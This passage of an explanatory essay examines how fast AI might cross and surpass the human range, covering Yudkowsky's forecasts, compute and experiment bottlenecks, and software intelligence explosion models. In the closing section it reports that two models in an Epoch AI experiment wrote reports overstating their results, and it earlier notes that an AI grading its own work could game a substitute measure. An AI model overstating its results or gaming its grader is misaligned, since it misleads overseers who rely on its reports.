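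The real delay could be about that long. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A thousandfold difference is about ten doublings, which would take three years at one doubling every 3.6 months, or almost six years at the earlier rate of one every seven months.

This calculation assumes that every skill improves at the same rate, which may not be true. Epoch AI found that AI progress had recently accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can use those checks to train models. If work that is harder to check improves more slowly, AI's abilities will become more uneven. AI could then cross the human range faster in each checkable skill but take longer to cross it in every skill.

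## 2023 to 2026: how the claim of a narrow range has been judged

Yudkowsky's diagram had suggested that AI would pass through the human range quickly, but in a 2023 interview he said that GPT-4 was "hanging out for longer in a weird, near-human space" than he had pictured. He explained that it is easier to imagine an AI with every ability than one with only some, so he had thought too little about the stage in between.

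He went further in 2025, when someone on the social network X told him that the diagram with the village idiot next to Einstein had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism", but said in his defense that the crossing had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history and that he had won a bet about it against his peers. He probably meant his bet with Christiano about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His post started a long argument on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, over what he had claimed and whether the claim had failed.

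### Checking the 7%

Seven per cent of 75 years is

0.07 × 75 = 5.25 years.

Counted back from 2025, this period starts in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. Yudkowsky didn't say which starting date he used, and he thought AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. The table includes several starting points. Its end point is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so it covers only mathematics, and it counts AI's history from 1950.

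| Starting point | Date | Time to the proof | Share of AI's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person, on the capabilities index | December 2022 | 47 months | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 44 months | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 30 months | 3.3% |
| o1 | September 2024 | 26 months | 2.9% |

Every share is below 7%, so Yudkowsky's arithmetic is sound. On the index as a whole, AI is projected to take 58 months to go from the level of the average person to that of the top performer, which it would reach in 2027. Those 58 months are 6.3% of the history up to then.

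But a share of the calendar makes the human range look narrower than it was in effort. Training computation for the largest AI models has lately grown by 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, against 0.14 for chess programs, so one recent year adds as much as five of the earlier ones. At the older pace, 5.25 years of recent growth would have taken about 26 years, and

26 / (70 + 26) ≈ 27%.

This comparison is rough, since it leaves out improvements in algorithms and treats chess as typical of early AI. But it suggests that developers put far more than 7% of the effort into the human range.

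The diagram also shows the step from chimpanzee to village idiot as many times longer than the step from village idiot to Einstein. After GPT-4 came out, one LessWrong user proposed treating GPT-2 as roughly a chimpanzee and GPT-4, released four years later, as somewhat above the village idiot. The user reasoned that if the next step were much smaller, an AI at Einstein's level should arrive within about a year. In mathematics, it took 44 months to get from GPT-4 to the Riemann hypothesis, nearly as long as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. With these labels, the two steps look about equal. The labels are loose, though, because GPT-2 could write paragraphs but couldn't do most of what a chimpanzee does.

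### How fast is fast?

In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky defined a fast increase in ability as one that takes "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Alexander once described a similarly sudden takeoff, in which an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and begun to build a ring around the sun. AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, but it did so more than three and a half years after GPT-4 came close to adults at school arithmetic. The claim was wrong if it meant that AI would cross the range in hours or weeks.

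Some of Yudkowsky's defenders doubted that he had meant anything so extreme. But a former employee of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, had understood him to mean that AI would go from almost useless for intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. The former employee thought that many of MIRI's other predictions made sense only on that assumption.

But both Yudkowsky's definition and Alexander's picture involve an AI that improves itself. People still directed the research that produced the models of 2023 to 2026, even when AI wrote much of the code. The slow crossing therefore counts against the idea that AI would quickly surpass humans as soon as it came near their level, but it doesn't test what happens after AI takes over the research.

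The crossing looks quick when measured in years. Chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner to champion, and language models are on course to cross a much broader range of tests in about five. One participant in the LessWrong argument would still call the progress "damn close to a vertical curve" even if getting from the village idiot to Einstein took another ten years and two theoretical breakthroughs. Hardly any plausible result could have counted against the claim under a standard that loose.

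Christiano's economic test gives another answer. World output has not yet doubled within a four-year period, so even the slow first stage of takeoff, as he defines it, is incomplete. If AI went straight from its present effect on the economy to doubling output within a year, that would be a fast takeoff by his definition, even though the abilities behind it had taken years to develop.

### The room above humans

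Adam Scholl, who took part in the LessWrong argument, didn't see how language models could have refuted the diagram. He had understood it to mean that we can learn little about how much intelligence is possible from the differences we know among people or between people and animals. Another reader agreed that the diagram has no bearing on how long AI will take to equal Einstein.

Scholl's is a fair reading of the 2008 essay, which gives no number of years, and it persuaded the person who had opened the discussion to withdraw the criticism. Yudkowsky then wrote that there was no need to withdraw it, because he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein" and hadn't been thinking of the space above Einstein. Scholl's reading can therefore defend the essay, but not Yudkowsky's forecast.

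Another participant argued that the essay had aged well because the leading AI models are so similar. GPT-5 and Meta's weaker Llama 4 share most of their design and differ in adjustments to the network and its training, much as Yudkowsky thought the brains of Einstein and the village idiot differed by "engine tweaks". The comparison is a good one, but it also supports his critics, because developers needed years of research and far more computation to get from the weaker models to the stronger ones. As with Grace's rocket cars, similarity in design is a poor guide to how much work an improvement takes.

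### Learning from human text

Thane Ruthenis, who had argued in *A Bear Case* (2025) that people overrate language models, thought the human range might be narrow after all. He blamed the slow crossing on how developers train these models. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote. Because the internet has so many examples of ordinary human thinking, this stage can take a network from random settings to roughly human level in months. There is no comparable amount of text by geniuses, so every further gain requires new research by people, and progress slows.

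Language models also depend on human knowledge, although they can seem not to. Their designers put in little of their own, but the training text is full of other people's. Researchers often cite the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods that build in researchers' own understanding. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026) points out that Sutton was writing about the knowledge of the people who design the systems, not the knowledge in the training text.

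Cunningham (2023) argued in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that a model can surpass the people it learns from. One way is to learn to give the most common answer. If five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 84% of the time, so a model that does this will be more accurate than any of them. This removes scattered errors only if most people tend to answer correctly, and it can't produce a proof that nobody has thought of.

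Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ruthenis that measured progress showed no slowdown. He said time horizons had grown at least as fast after GPT-4 as before it, and scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation. Ruthenis replied that this was the wrong measurement, because he was comparing the months one model takes to go from nothing to human level with the years researchers take to improve on it.

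Greenblatt was therefore talking about development time, while Ruthenis was comparing training time with development time. A model's first training run will always look sudden compared with the decades before it or the years of research after it, so the contrast is not evidence that progress slows down at human level.

A better test of Ruthenis's explanation is whether successive models improved more slowly once they had absorbed most human text. They did for a while, since the capabilities index stalled for almost a year after GPT-4. Progress accelerated once developers began training models to reason at length by rewarding correct answers that a computer could check. Time horizons now double faster too. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026), a review of progress up to March, lists persistent limitations and concludes that AI had reached "a meaningful inflection point".

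If imitation did cause a slowdown, it was short, and a different kind of training ended it. Ruthenis's explanation does better at predicting where AI remains weak. AI still falls short of skilled people in work that computers can't grade, where developers can't generate new problems and check the answers without a human teacher.

### A rate in IQ points

The 2026 essay *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* tries to measure how fast AI is moving when it enters the human range. Some IQ tests rely on the fact that a person's chance of answering a given question correctly rises along an S-shaped curve as their IQ increases, typically going from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. AI models go from 10% to 90% on a typical benchmark as effective compute grows about tenfold. Matching the two curves gives about 50 IQ points for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

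Nearly everyone has an IQ between 55 and 145, a spread of 90 points, so the human range would be

90 / 50 = 1.8 orders of magnitude

wide. With effective compute growing about tenfold a year, AI would cross it in a little under two years. The author, who had expected a narrower range, found nearly two orders of magnitude surprisingly wide.

Actual test results have risen more slowly. On a set of IQ questions that its maker keeps off the internet, the best models' scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. At that rate the full 90 points would take 4.5 to 6 years, which is close to the five years on the capabilities index. The author thinks uneven abilities account for the difference, because questions that are unusually hard for a model hold down its total score.

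The exchange rate is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. One reader also objected that benchmark curves are smooth because of how people design the tests, since nobody releases one that models have already mastered. And a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, so its curve should be wider than the curve for any single IQ test question. The slower rate is more believable because it comes from testing models on the questions.

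The author expects AI to pass human level without stopping, but to slow somewhat beyond it. To use ten times more computation efficiently, developers need about three times as much training data. To make a model smarter than the people it learns from, they also need some of that data to be better than anything people have written, so someone has to create it.

### Knowledge in place of intelligence

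Another explanation in the LessWrong argument was that language models' vast knowledge makes them seem cleverer than they are. Performance on a task depends on both knowledge and reasoning, and a model trained on a large part of what people have written can use that knowledge to make up for mediocre reasoning. The commenter who proposed this thought extra knowledge improves performance less than extra intelligence does. If so, AI would cross the human range slowly when developers mostly add knowledge, even if only a small difference in the brain separates an ordinary person from a genius.

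The commenter suggested measuring intelligence by how many examples a learner needs. A person improves more from a thousand games of chess than a program does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related point in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for training exercises that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that there would be no point in teaching models these skills beforehand if they were about to learn on the job as people do.

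A critic of this explanation doubted that knowledge and intelligence are separate. People who learn to solve one kind of problem often fail to apply the skill to another, and some Nobel laureates hold foolish opinions outside their field. Experiments also suggest that human infants differ from chimpanzees more in how readily they copy others than in how well they solve problems. Much of what we call general intelligence may therefore be a large stock of learned methods.

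The critic also responded to the point about games, saying that developers have hardly tried to make game programs learn from few examples, because a program can easily generate more by playing against itself. Game networks are also tiny, and larger networks need fewer examples to learn the same thing. The critic roughly estimated that a game network is about a hundredth of the size of a language model, which is itself between a tenth and a hundredth of the size of a brain.

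Results from 2026 have weakened the strongest version of the knowledge explanation. No model could have looked up a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though it could have drawn on more known techniques than any mathematician has. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3's puzzles is also hard to explain by facts learned from books. But models still struggled with Epoch AI's board game, which tests the kind of learning the commenter had in mind. These results still fit a narrower version of the explanation, in which models reason well about a problem in front of them but learn slowly from experience.

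### A different kind of AI

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks language models are the wrong systems for testing the claim of a narrow range. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argued that a future kind of AI that learns more like the brain will go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence after perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research (30 person-years is three years of work for a team of ten). In *AI 2027*, a scenario about language models and their successors, crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years.

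Byrnes expects so little work because he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core. Language models became useful by copying people, long before they could work much out for themselves. A system that doesn't copy people has to reach human understanding on its own, as AlphaZero did with chess, so he expects it to do nothing impressive until its designers have almost finished. He also questions what could hold it back after that, since researchers who got stuck could consult about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain.

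Greenblatt argued that a simple core doesn't guarantee fast development. He wrote that one could explain the core of a modern language model in about 30 pages, yet getting from that idea to the models of 2025 took years of research. He expects researchers to build a worse version of the new system first, perhaps one that needs a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts. They would probably combine it with language models, which would make its arrival more gradual.

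He also disputed the lesson of DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of a training run. That is less than three times the computation. But the final version used a larger network and apparently needed more computation to reach the same levels. Greenblatt's estimate for the distance from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman program was 30 to 300 times more computation. If computation grew fivefold a year, that would take

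log(30) / log(5) ≈ 2.1 years to log(300) / log(5) ≈ 3.5 years.

It could take much less if developers moved the new system onto data centres they had already built for language models, as Greenblatt acknowledged.

Another objection to Byrnes is that the brain's method must consist of many separate improvements, each useful when it appeared, because natural selection keeps a change only if it helps at once. If there are twenty such improvements and each is hard to discover, researchers might find a few, build a modestly capable system, and spend years on the rest. One reader replied that copying differs from evolving, since steam engines developed step by step, but a modern engine copied piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in place.

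Byrnes answered that he counts a new system as impressive only if it does things language models can't. This makes his prediction easier to satisfy as language models improve. A system could have beaten GPT-4 and still been far from superintelligence, but one that beats the models of late 2026 must already be better than the best people, at least in mathematics, so it has much less distance left to cover.

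In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander accepts that AGI might need a new approach but asks how new it would have to be. He arranges the history of language models as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017 and written reasoning in 2024. He argues that because the brain is a neural network, AGI will very likely be one too, and that it will probably use deep learning. If AGI branches off late in the tree, the history of language models should be a reasonable guide to how it develops. Byrnes's prediction depends on AGI branching off earlier, and no such system exists to test it on.

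A brain-like AI might also cross the human range faster because its weaknesses would probably resemble ours. While a program is far below human level, it wins where its strongest abilities matter most. Near the top, its weakest abilities decide whether it beats people, and these have to be fixed one by one. Chess programs were superhuman at spotting short tactics for years before they could beat champions. Humans and chimpanzees probably have similar weaknesses, so evolution could improve one into the other without meeting new ones. Language models have very different weaknesses from ours, so the speed of that last step in evolution may be a poor guide to how fast they will improve.

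### Geniuses or gods

The AI safety researcher Joar Skalse also questioned whether AI will end up far above us, which is a separate claim from the narrow range. In *How Smart Are Humans?*, he suggests that we might be only 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates, and that most of the remaining difference in what we achieve comes from language, which lets each generation build on the last. He is responding to the usual argument that we have sent things into space and no animal has, so intelligence must vary enormously and humans are unlikely to be at the top. Since AI can't get the same boost from language a second time, the result might be "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

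This resembles Hanson's argument about culture, and there is little direct evidence for it. Skalse mentions children who grew up among animals and were not obviously better at solving problems than the animals. He and his readers acknowledge that such cases are poorly documented and that children who grew up without language had often suffered severe neglect.

Skalse's readers objected, much as Yudkowsky had to Hanson, that AIs could share knowledge far better than people can, and added that two AIs might one day be merged. Another reader thought that a genius running 10,000 times faster, in 10,000 copies, would count as a god anyway. Skalse agreed that such systems would probably end up with most of the power on Earth. He still thought it mattered whether their advantage came from copies and speed or from better ways of thinking, because people could limit copies and speed by controlling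 chips, memory and data. They would have less control over a system that kept finding better ways to think on the same hardware. Such a system is possible only if the methods used by the brain and the first AGI are far from the best that exist.

The IQ essay reaches a similar conclusion from computation. If each tenfold increase in computation adds 50 points, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 takes 18 such increases, and the author doubts that chips and algorithms can supply more than about ten. The author forecasts an IQ of 300 to 500 in the early 2030s, unless AI greatly speeds up its own development. No test could confirm an IQ of 300, but the argument that equal gains in ability need ever more computation doesn't depend on using IQ as the measure.

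A LessWrong writer who uses the name Towards Keeperhood (2024) argued nearly the opposite in *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*: small changes near the level of a genius might bring an AI very large gains in what it can do. The writer's example was Einstein, who in 1905 explained the random motion of small particles, proposed that light comes in packets and published special relativity. According to the writer, Einstein was only somewhat better than the other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, yet he achieved far more, and his brain hadn't needed three times as much training as theirs.

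The simplest objection is that Einstein only had to be slightly better than his rivals to make discoveries just out of their reach, and this would be true at any level of ability. Another reader suggested that evolution never tuned most brains for abstract physics, so a lucky variation could make a large difference. AI developers already tune their models for abstract reasoning and may have no such easy gain left.

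Achievement can also jump while ability rises smoothly. Suppose a discovery takes ten steps, and a researcher has an 80% chance of getting each one right. The chance of completing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the chance at each step rises to 90%, the chance of completing all ten rises to 35%, more than three times as high. On the IQ essay's curve, going from 80% to 90% at each step takes only about nine points.

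Mathematics in 2026 fits this account quite well. The best score on the capabilities index had been rising at a fairly steady rate, yet AI went from olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis within 16 months. Forecasting depends on many separate judgements rather than a long chain of steps that all have to be right, and the best bots have so far only matched the best human team at it.

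## 2025 to 2026: computing power, experiments and research effort as limits

People directed the research behind the models of 2026, and AI companies kept buying more chips to train them. A human-level system could take over much of the research. But it would still need chips and electricity, would have to wait for experiments and training runs to finish, and might run short of material to learn from in some fields.

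### Chips and electricity

AI as a whole could surpass people even if no single system became cleverer than a person, because developers could run more copies. 凤凰网's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper by Genewein and colleagues, describes a company that starts with 1,000 copies of a human-level system. If the number grows tenfold a year, the company has 100 million copies after five years. Slightly more than half of that growth, in orders of magnitude, comes from buying more and better chips. If the chips stayed the same and the algorithms improved threefold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues use, the company would have about 243,000 copies after five years.

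Chips were scarce in 2026. The blogger digidai reports in *Google DeepMind After the Merger* (2026) that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected the company to remain "supply constrained" throughout the year because it could not build data centres fast enough.

Electricity is a slower-moving limit. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, Enlit World reports in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The International Energy Agency projects that they will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency says that delays in grid connections limit growth, as do shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. Planned projects in Texas,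 Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support.

On that projection, electricity use roughly doubles in five years. Training computation for the largest models has been growing fivefold a year, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by

5⁵ = 3,125.

To keep up the trend, chips would have to do about 1,500 times as much computation per unit of electricity, or the largest training run would have to use a much bigger share of the world's supply. A combination of the two could sustain the trend for a few years, but the share can only grow so far, a limit that Davidson's 2023 model includes.

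An AI that designed a much better chip would also have to wait for someone to manufacture it. People who forecast a very fast takeoff therefore focus on software, which a company can improve using the chips it already has.

### Waiting for experiments

Much of AI research consists of waiting. A researcher has an idea, writes code to test it, runs the experiment on chips that colleagues also want, and studies the result. AI that writes code instantly speeds up only one of these steps. 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, applies Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If one part of a job takes a fraction f of the time and becomes s times as fast, then

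overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes 100 times as fast, the project goes about 1.98 times as fast. Infinitely fast coding would only raise this to 2.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, expected a larger benefit. They guessed that AI at the level of the best human programmers would make coding about 100 times as fast and software research as a whole five times as fast. By Amdahl's law, faster coding alone would produce that overall speedup only if coding had taken up 81% of research time. They reasoned that researchers would also run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully and waste less computation.

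They also interviewed AI researchers, who thought that with a tenth of their computing power they would progress 40% more slowly. Suppose a company had ten times as many researchers and the same chips. Each would have a tenth of the computing power and work at 60% of the usual speed, so together they would make

10 × 0.6 = 6 times

as much progress, minus whatever they lost by duplicating each other's work. On this evidence, a shortage of chips reduces the value of extra researchers without removing it. But no one has managed a laboratory with hundreds of times the usual labour and no extra chips, so these guesses may be poor guides to one.

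Training time also limits how fast AI can improve. A better algorithm doesn't improve an AI until the company has trained a model with it, and the largest runs last for months. If each model had to finish a 100-day run before it could help design the next, there would be at most three or four generations a year, however quickly the AI thinks.

Data may also limit progress on work that computers can't grade. 虎嗅网's article notes that this includes most scientific breakthroughs and new AI designs. If an AI grades its own work by a substitute measure, it may learn to score well on that measure while getting worse at the real task.

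### Learning outside the laboratory

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan debated in April 2025 whether the outside world limits how fast AI can improve. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought it did. He argued that an agent that books travel has to encounter real failures before it can learn to handle them, and collecting those failures takes time. People may also refuse to use it while it still makes expensive mistakes. Self-driving cars needed years of road testing for both reasons.

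Cotra asked whether AI could learn most of what it needs for real-world work from games, code and simulations. She suggested that with enough of this practice, an AI might need only 10,000 examples of real legal work to become a lawyer, instead of 10 million. Narayanan agreed that this would count strongly against his view. He said the most convincing evidence would be an AI that learned almost entirely in a laboratory to do something like drive, or draft a good legal complaint after talking to the client.

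Narayanan and Cotra also disagreed about why capable systems are unreliable. Narayanan saw several separate barriers, including cost, missing context and vulnerability to malicious instructions. Cotra suspected that one or two weak abilities might explain most of the unreliability, especially noticing one's own mistakes and learning from few examples. If so, raising those abilities to human level could make AI reliable in many jobs at once. Models still seemed weak at learning from experience in July 2026, when they struggled with Epoch AI's board game.

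Narayanan and Cotra disagreed partly about where the effects would appear first. Narayanan predicted that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies. Cotra feared that companies would use AI mainly to speed up AI research, and turn to other uses only after AI was far more capable. Her scenario avoids most of the speed limit, because a company can test a new algorithm on its own computers without persuading customers to take part. The limit would still apply to full superintelligence, which must be much better than the best humans at law, medicine and management as well as at AI research.

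### Software that speeds up its own improvement

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) of Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimate how far AI software could improve without additional chips. They start from AI that can do all the research at an AI company, which they define as being able to replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. Software "doubles" when it improves by an amount equivalent to running twice as many copies on the same chips.

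Their central quantity, r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. It is much the same as the first return that Tadepalli estimates. A simple version of the argument takes two steps:

1. To double software once more, total research input has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last.
2. Because the AIs do the research, the last doubling of software also doubled the labour available.

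Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2, the work grows 1.78-fold while the labour doubles, so each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. Ten doublings take about 6.3 times as long as the first one alone. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, and ten take about 24.6 times as long as the first.

Davidson and Houlden's own formula changes more slowly, because doubling the labour doesn't double the speed of research. Researchers who work in parallel duplicate some effort, and half of software progress is assumed to come from computation for experiments, which stays fixed. The ratio between one doubling and the next becomes

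2^(p(1/r − 1)),

where p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when labour doubles. Their median for p is 0.3, so twice the labour makes research only 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23 times as fast. They also assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the best that is physically possible, about 44 doublings away in the median case.

| Time for ten doublings, in multiples of the first | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
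|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 6.3 | 24.6 |
| With p = 0.3 and r constant | 8.6 | 12.8 |
| With p = 0.3 and r falling to zero over 44 doublings | 9.0 | 14.0 |

Progress still speeds up at first if r is above one and slows down if r is below one, but the difference is much smaller than the simple formula suggests. The starting speed matters more. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation would make progress about eight times as fast, so the first doubling would take 11 days. Ten doublings would then take a little over three months if r is 1.2 and a little over five months if r is 0.8. Without the initial speed-up, they would take more than two years in either case.

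The eightfold figure already allows for scarce chips. Each company would have 900 times as much research labour, but in the simplest version of their model this speeds up software progress only about 15-fold:

30^0.3 × 30^0.5 ≈ 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15.

They lowered this to a median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easy improvements.

Their value for r starts from a measurement and then goes through five adjustments.

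| What the estimate takes into account | Value of r |
|---|---|
| Measured progress in image-recognition software | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training, such as better prompts and tools | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't exploit ever larger computers | 1.7 |
| Software has used up more of the easy improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

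Most of the adjustments are judgements. For the first, Davidson and Houlden chose to multiply by 2, which lies between the roughly 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. If they had used 1.7 and kept the other steps, r would have been about 1, the dividing line between acceleration and slowdown. Their stated range for r is 0.4 to 3.6.

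The distance to the physical limit is even less certain. They estimate that training could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before reaching it. About four of those orders of magnitude would bring AI to the learning efficiency of people, since a person's brain does roughly 10²⁴ operations in 30 years of learning and the first fully automated researcher might need 10²⁸ to train. The rest would come from improving on the brain. One way is to combine the best genetic variants found in different people, which they think could add more than 100 IQ points and improve efficiency by a factor of 3 to 10. On this estimate, genetic differences between people account for at most one order of magnitude of the whole distance.

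With every input at its median, software would double about 26 times in the first year, compared with four times a year recently. That is 6.5 years of software progress, or a little over three years of overall AI progress, assuming software accounts for half of recent progress. In about 60% of the simulations, AI made at least three years' progress within one year, and in about 20% it made at least ten years' progress in that time. These figures assume that nobody pauses the research to check that it is safe.

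Davidson and Houlden also tested whether long training runs would change the result. A company could use some of its software gains to shorten the runs, so progress would accelerate more slowly but wouldn't stop. The test changed their probabilities by only one or two percentage points. Their assumption about experiments is a greater weakness, because it lets labour substitute for computation without limit. Enough clever researchers could then always make up for a shortage of chips. The economists Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that such an explosion would continue beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

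### The AI Futures Model

A group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland published a different model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, in December 2025. In this model, takeoff starts with an "automated coder", an AI that can replace all the programmers at a leading AI company, and ends with superintelligence. To count as superintelligence, an AI has to be ahead of the best humans on almost any cognitive task by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

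Once AI does all the coding, progress depends mostly on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The model assumes that experiments chosen by the best researcher in a thousand are worth 3.7 times as much as those chosen by the median one. An AI researcher that was ahead of the best human by twice that gap would have a taste of

3.7 × 3.7² ≈ 51

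times the median. A reader who discussed the model with its developers didn't know whether anyone so far above the human median would really find ideas 50 times as good. People have never measured skill that far above the best humans, and stretching the human scale to three times its observed length is a guess.

The forecasters also used the human range to estimate how quickly AI's research taste would improve, by looking at how quickly AI had crossed that range on other measures. Slow crossings therefore imply a slow takeoff in this model, even after AI has replaced every human researcher.

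The model can produce a self-accelerating process from taste alone. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, which leads to better AI, which has better taste. Whether this accelerates depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes

2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

times as long as the last. This has the same form as the simple formula for r, with r at about 0.79. The doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. Takeoff can continue in the others, because the company keeps acquiring chips.

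Computing power is also a stricter limit here than in Davidson and Houlden's model. The difference is in how well labour L can replace computation C. If the two have equal weight, research output is

(½Lᵏ + ½Cᵏ)^(1/k),

where a more negative k makes replacement harder. Davidson and Houlden's assumption corresponds to k approaching zero, and the AI Futures Model uses about −0.155. The table shows how much faster research goes with a fixed amount of computation, before any loss from duplicated work.

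| Value of k | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 30 times | No limit |
| −0.155 | 13 times | 87 times |
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |

If k is −1, nearly all the extra labour would be wasted. Nobody can observe k directly for a company with 900 times its present labour until such a company exists, so this disagreement could last until then.

With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and 43% in less than three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out how AI could speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo also expected a faster takeoff than the model's. Their April 2025 forecast had a median of about one year from a slightly stronger starting point. In that forecast, people working without AI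 help would have needed 19 years to get from AI that matches the best human AI researcher to AI that is vastly better, but AI would speed up the work by a factor rising from 25 to 250, cutting the time to a few months.

The start of takeoff is also hard to date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for having 33 parameters and offers an alternative with eight. In the AI Futures Model, changing only the parameter that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

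The forecasters partly dealt with this problem in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates how much AI speeds up programmers and extrapolates that instead. Kokotajlo's median was that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

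log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months,

until about May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a present speed-up of four times, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. A METR study found at most 1.2 times, though METR thought its figure was too low, and starting from there the wait would be 33 months.

The update also added the time needed to train each new model, which made takeoff somewhat slower. Lifland partly offset this after seeing results from an unpublished evaluation, by estimating that research taste improves about a tenth faster than he had previously assumed. Preliminary results from the same evaluators suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

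### How much research AI was doing in 2026

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about AI companies' growing use of AI. Some thought it was a step towards fully automated research, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. In May 2026, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that AI was good enough to "automate a major component of AI R&D". His reason was that most people he met at leading AI companies now coded entirely through AI.

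By September 2026, AI wrote 91.3% of Google DeepMind's code changes, 虎嗅网 reports, but only 11.9% of completed changes needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, made repeated corrections or rewrote important parts. In October, the company reported that AI had not significantly sped up its overall progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed one unusually strong model to more computing power and organisational investment.

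Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. Here the term means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much weaker than AI that does the research alone. Both accounts can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more research effort every year to progress at the same rate, and AI may be supplying it. Progress may also have sped up after the October report, but Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement that would show this.

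Anthropic described a larger role for AI in June 2026, saying that people made only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its work, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports. That small share can still matter a great deal if it includes the choice of what to work on. Anthropic also said that AI had not yet achieved full self-improvement, in which it designs its own successor without human help.

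Two experiments tested that kind of choice more directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

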